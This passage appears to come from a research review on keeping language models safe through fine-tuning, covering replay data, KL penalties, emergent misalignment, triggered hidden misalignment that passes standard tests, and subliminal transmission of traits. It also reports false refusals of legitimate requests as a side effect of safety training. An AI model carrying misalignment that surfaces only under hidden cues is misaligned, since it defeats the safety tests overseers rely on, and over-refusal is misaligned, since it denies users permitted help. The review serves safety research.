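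Replay worked much better in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch and then fine-tuned them on 60,000 chemistry examples. Without replay, fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers on one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Adding 3,000 safety examples kept the rate at about 2% for every model. These examples came from the models' own post-training data, whereas Qi and colleagues substituted a public safety dataset, which may account for much of the difference in results. A trainer without the original safety data could generate replacement examples by having the original model answer harmful prompts, but neither experiment tested this.

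How a model is taught safety may also affect how well that safety survives later fine-tuning. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) transferred safety behaviour from a teacher model that had learned it in pretraining to a student model, then fine-tuned the student on GSM8K. Safety held up better when the student had learned from its own answers than from the teacher's. Learning from the teacher's answers sometimes made the student's safety less robust than ordinary safety training did.

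### Defences against emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on bad data from one narrow domain can make a model behave badly in general. This is called *emergent misalignment*, and Betley and colleagues observed it in models trained on insecure code. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may not notice such data, so it needs defences that work during training and still let customers teach the model legitimate tasks.

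Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defences, mainly in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- **KL penalty:** The loss includes a KL penalty from the original model, computed on the new training data.
- **Preventive steering:** During training, the trainer adds a direction associated with malicious behaviour to the model's internal values. The weights then have less reason to move that way themselves, and the trainer removes the addition afterwards.
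- **Inoculation prompting:** A system prompt asks for bad behaviour during training, so that the model connects the behaviour with that prompt.
- **Interleaving:** The trainer mixes in ordinary chat examples equal to 5% of the new data.

They also tried selecting chat examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the original model did. They removed refusals from the selection because refusals made the trained model's answers less coherent.

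The first two columns below give the percentages of misaligned and incoherent answers to general questions, averaged over four datasets of bad code or bad legal, medical and security advice. The other columns show accuracy on legitimate tasks: algebra in which the operators have swapped meanings, questions in Faroese, and GSM8K, which a 3-billion-parameter model learned by RL.

| Defence | Misaligned | Incoherent | Swapped operators | Faroese | Mathematics by RL |
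| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 35.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 13.4 | 35.7 | 40.3 | – |

The KL penalty and preventive steering nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but each stopped the model from learning one legitimate task. With the KL penalty, the model could not learn the swapped operators and scored near zero. The penalty applied to the same texts as the new task, which creates the conflict between old and new answers described earlier. That conflict doesn't fully explain the score, because a forward KL penalty with the weight used here, 0.1, would still let the model give each new token a probability of about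 91%. With preventive steering, RL lowered the model's mathematics score below the 66.3% it had before training.

Selected chat examples gave the best overall balance. When the original model wrote new answers to the random chat prompts, the results were about as safe as with the dataset's answers (1.9% misaligned) and more coherent (14.5% incoherent). This is further evidence for letting the original model write replay answers. A fifth defence, penalising changes in the model's internal values, had almost no effect on misalignment.

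Most of these figures come from single runs, and the test uses open-ended questions rather than harmful requests. The selected examples contain no obvious refusals, so a trainer who uses them still needs separate replay data to protect refusals.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to adopt a persona in one domain and measured how often it appeared there and elsewhere. The two rates fell close to a straight line when plotted on a scale that stretches rates near 0% and 100%, and models of different sizes and families shared this line. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so gentler settings reduced the persona's spread mainly because the model learned it less well. Training only the later layers changed the line itself. For unsafe behaviour, it reduced the spread while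 the model still learned the behaviour strongly in the training domain.

### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Mixing in good data can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On ordinary questions, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when the system prompt included an instruction to answer in a code template, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%, even when insecure code made up only 20% of the data.

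After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, models could also pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues. Such cues could still trigger misaligned answers after inoculation prompting too. On-policy data and written reasoning each generally reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it.

Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code with an educational framing, when the test questions resembled the training prompts. The same data had seemed harmless in Betley and colleagues' original experiments.

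Kaczér and colleagues tested their defences on general questions, so the low rates of misalignment they found do not rule out hidden misalignment of this kind. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a model was trained on recipes, of which only the fish ones were harmful. It gave no misaligned answers to a question about making money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. A trainer should therefore repeat some of the safety tests with the new task's system prompt, output format and subject matter.

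Differences in answer length can also distort the results of safety experiments. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the experimenters matched the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Experiments that compare replay data for safety should therefore use answers of similar length.

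### Keeping a safety change narrow

A developer may want to change one behaviour, such as how a model handles a particular political topic, without changing anything else. A KL penalty on unrelated prompts seems well suited to this, because it doesn't directly penalise the intended change.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) used this approach to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse certain requests for political persuasion. Training combined next-token loss on refusals of harmful requests with forward KL from the original model on harmless prompts. The model learned to refuse the intended requests and became safer in other areas, but it also refused more legitimate requests.

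Harmless prompts from unrelated subjects give a model little information about where a new refusal should stop. The experimenters got better results by adding pairs of similar prompts, one to refuse and one to answer. On new prompts near the boundary between the two kinds, the false refusal rate was 3% to 8% with the pairs and as high as 49% without them. Training on helpful answers written by the model itself also led to fewer false refusals than training on answers from an outside dataset, though the model complied with harmful requests slightly more often.

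Soligo and colleagues (2026), as described by Kaczér and colleagues, argue that broad misalignment is easier for a model to learn than narrow misalignment because it takes a smaller weight change and is more stable. A KL penalty suppressed the broad misalignment, but the misalignment emerged after a small amount of further training without the penalty. If the same holds for other narrow changes, a trainer who starts a second stage of training should keep the penalty or test again for whether the behaviour has spread.

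### Does trained character last?

Developers also train models to have a character, meaning a stable set of values and habits such as honesty or openness to correction. Few studies test how well character survives later fine-tuning. *Open Character Training* (2025) instead tests how deep the character training goes, by having a trained model continue a conversation that the original model began.

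Available evidence suggests that values last longer if the model learns them early. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compares models trained on first-person reflections throughout pretraining, only near the end, or not at all. The reflections are about documents and were written to express the values in a constitution.

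After the chemistry training, all the models did worse on questions about the constitution and on unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The models that had seen reflections from the start still did best on both, but had no clear advantage in refusing harmful requests. A model can therefore keep more of its values and still lose its refusals. Replaying 5% safety data restored most of the lost performance on values too. The values comparison is a little uncertain because the chemistry training left the models unable to answer with a single letter, so the experimenters had to score them differently.

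*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers a possible reason why early training matters. Directions linked to character traits formed early in pretraining, and adding them to the activations of the fully trained OLMo-3 model still changed its behaviour. This shows that the directions survive later training, but not that the model still expresses the traits by default.

RL late in training may also make character more durable. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained an OpenAI model with RL in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. They then fine-tuned it on bad medical advice and did the same to the model from before this RL. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1:

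| Test | Without the RL | With the RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the one that had gone through RL. The traits themselves may not be the reason, because the comparison model had no RL of this kind, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any RL might have had a similar effect. They tested only one kind of harmful data. The trait training also slightly raised refusals in everyday conversations, to 2.7%, compared with 1.5% after an equal amount of standard RL.

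### Preserving faults along with everything else

Replay and KL penalties preserve a model's faults as well as its good behaviour. Before any fine-tuning, the Ministral-8B model in Cao and colleagues' study complied with 24.3% of harmful requests. A replay set of its own answers would teach it to keep doing so unless the trainer removed the harmful answers.

Reusing a model's outputs can also spread a fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in metaphors to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded such metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and some answers with such metaphors ended up in SFT data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned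 goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

A word filter works only if the fault is visible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model that started from the same weights and was trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too.

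The Fisher formula helps to explain why shared starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ that carries the trait. The student's KL from the teacher is then about ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F describes how strongly the weights affect predictions on the number sequences. A plain gradient step to reduce this KL changes the student's weights by ηFΔ, and:

step · Δ = η ΔᵀFΔ ≥ 0

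The step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. This doesn't guarantee that the trait will transfer, and it doesn't directly cover a teacher that has the same weights as the student and gets its trait from a system prompt.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile in open-weight models, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They used prompted teachers and kept only answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effect was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. When the teacher was prompted to love wolves, the student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but was only 12.9% with an empty one. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and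 colleagues had also found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply there.

Self-generated replay exactly meets the condition that teacher and student start from the same weights. If the original model writes the data without a special prompt, the two are identical at the start, so there is no new trait to transmit. The risk arises when the generator differs from the model the trainer wants to preserve. The generator may be an earlier fine-tuned version with an unwanted habit, or the original model with a system prompt that steers it towards certain subjects and that the trainer later drops. Deleting every text that mentions the habit might not prevent its transmission. It is safer to generate replay data from a clean copy, keep any steering prompt neutral in tone, and test the trained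 model for the generator's known quirks under the same system prompt as in training.
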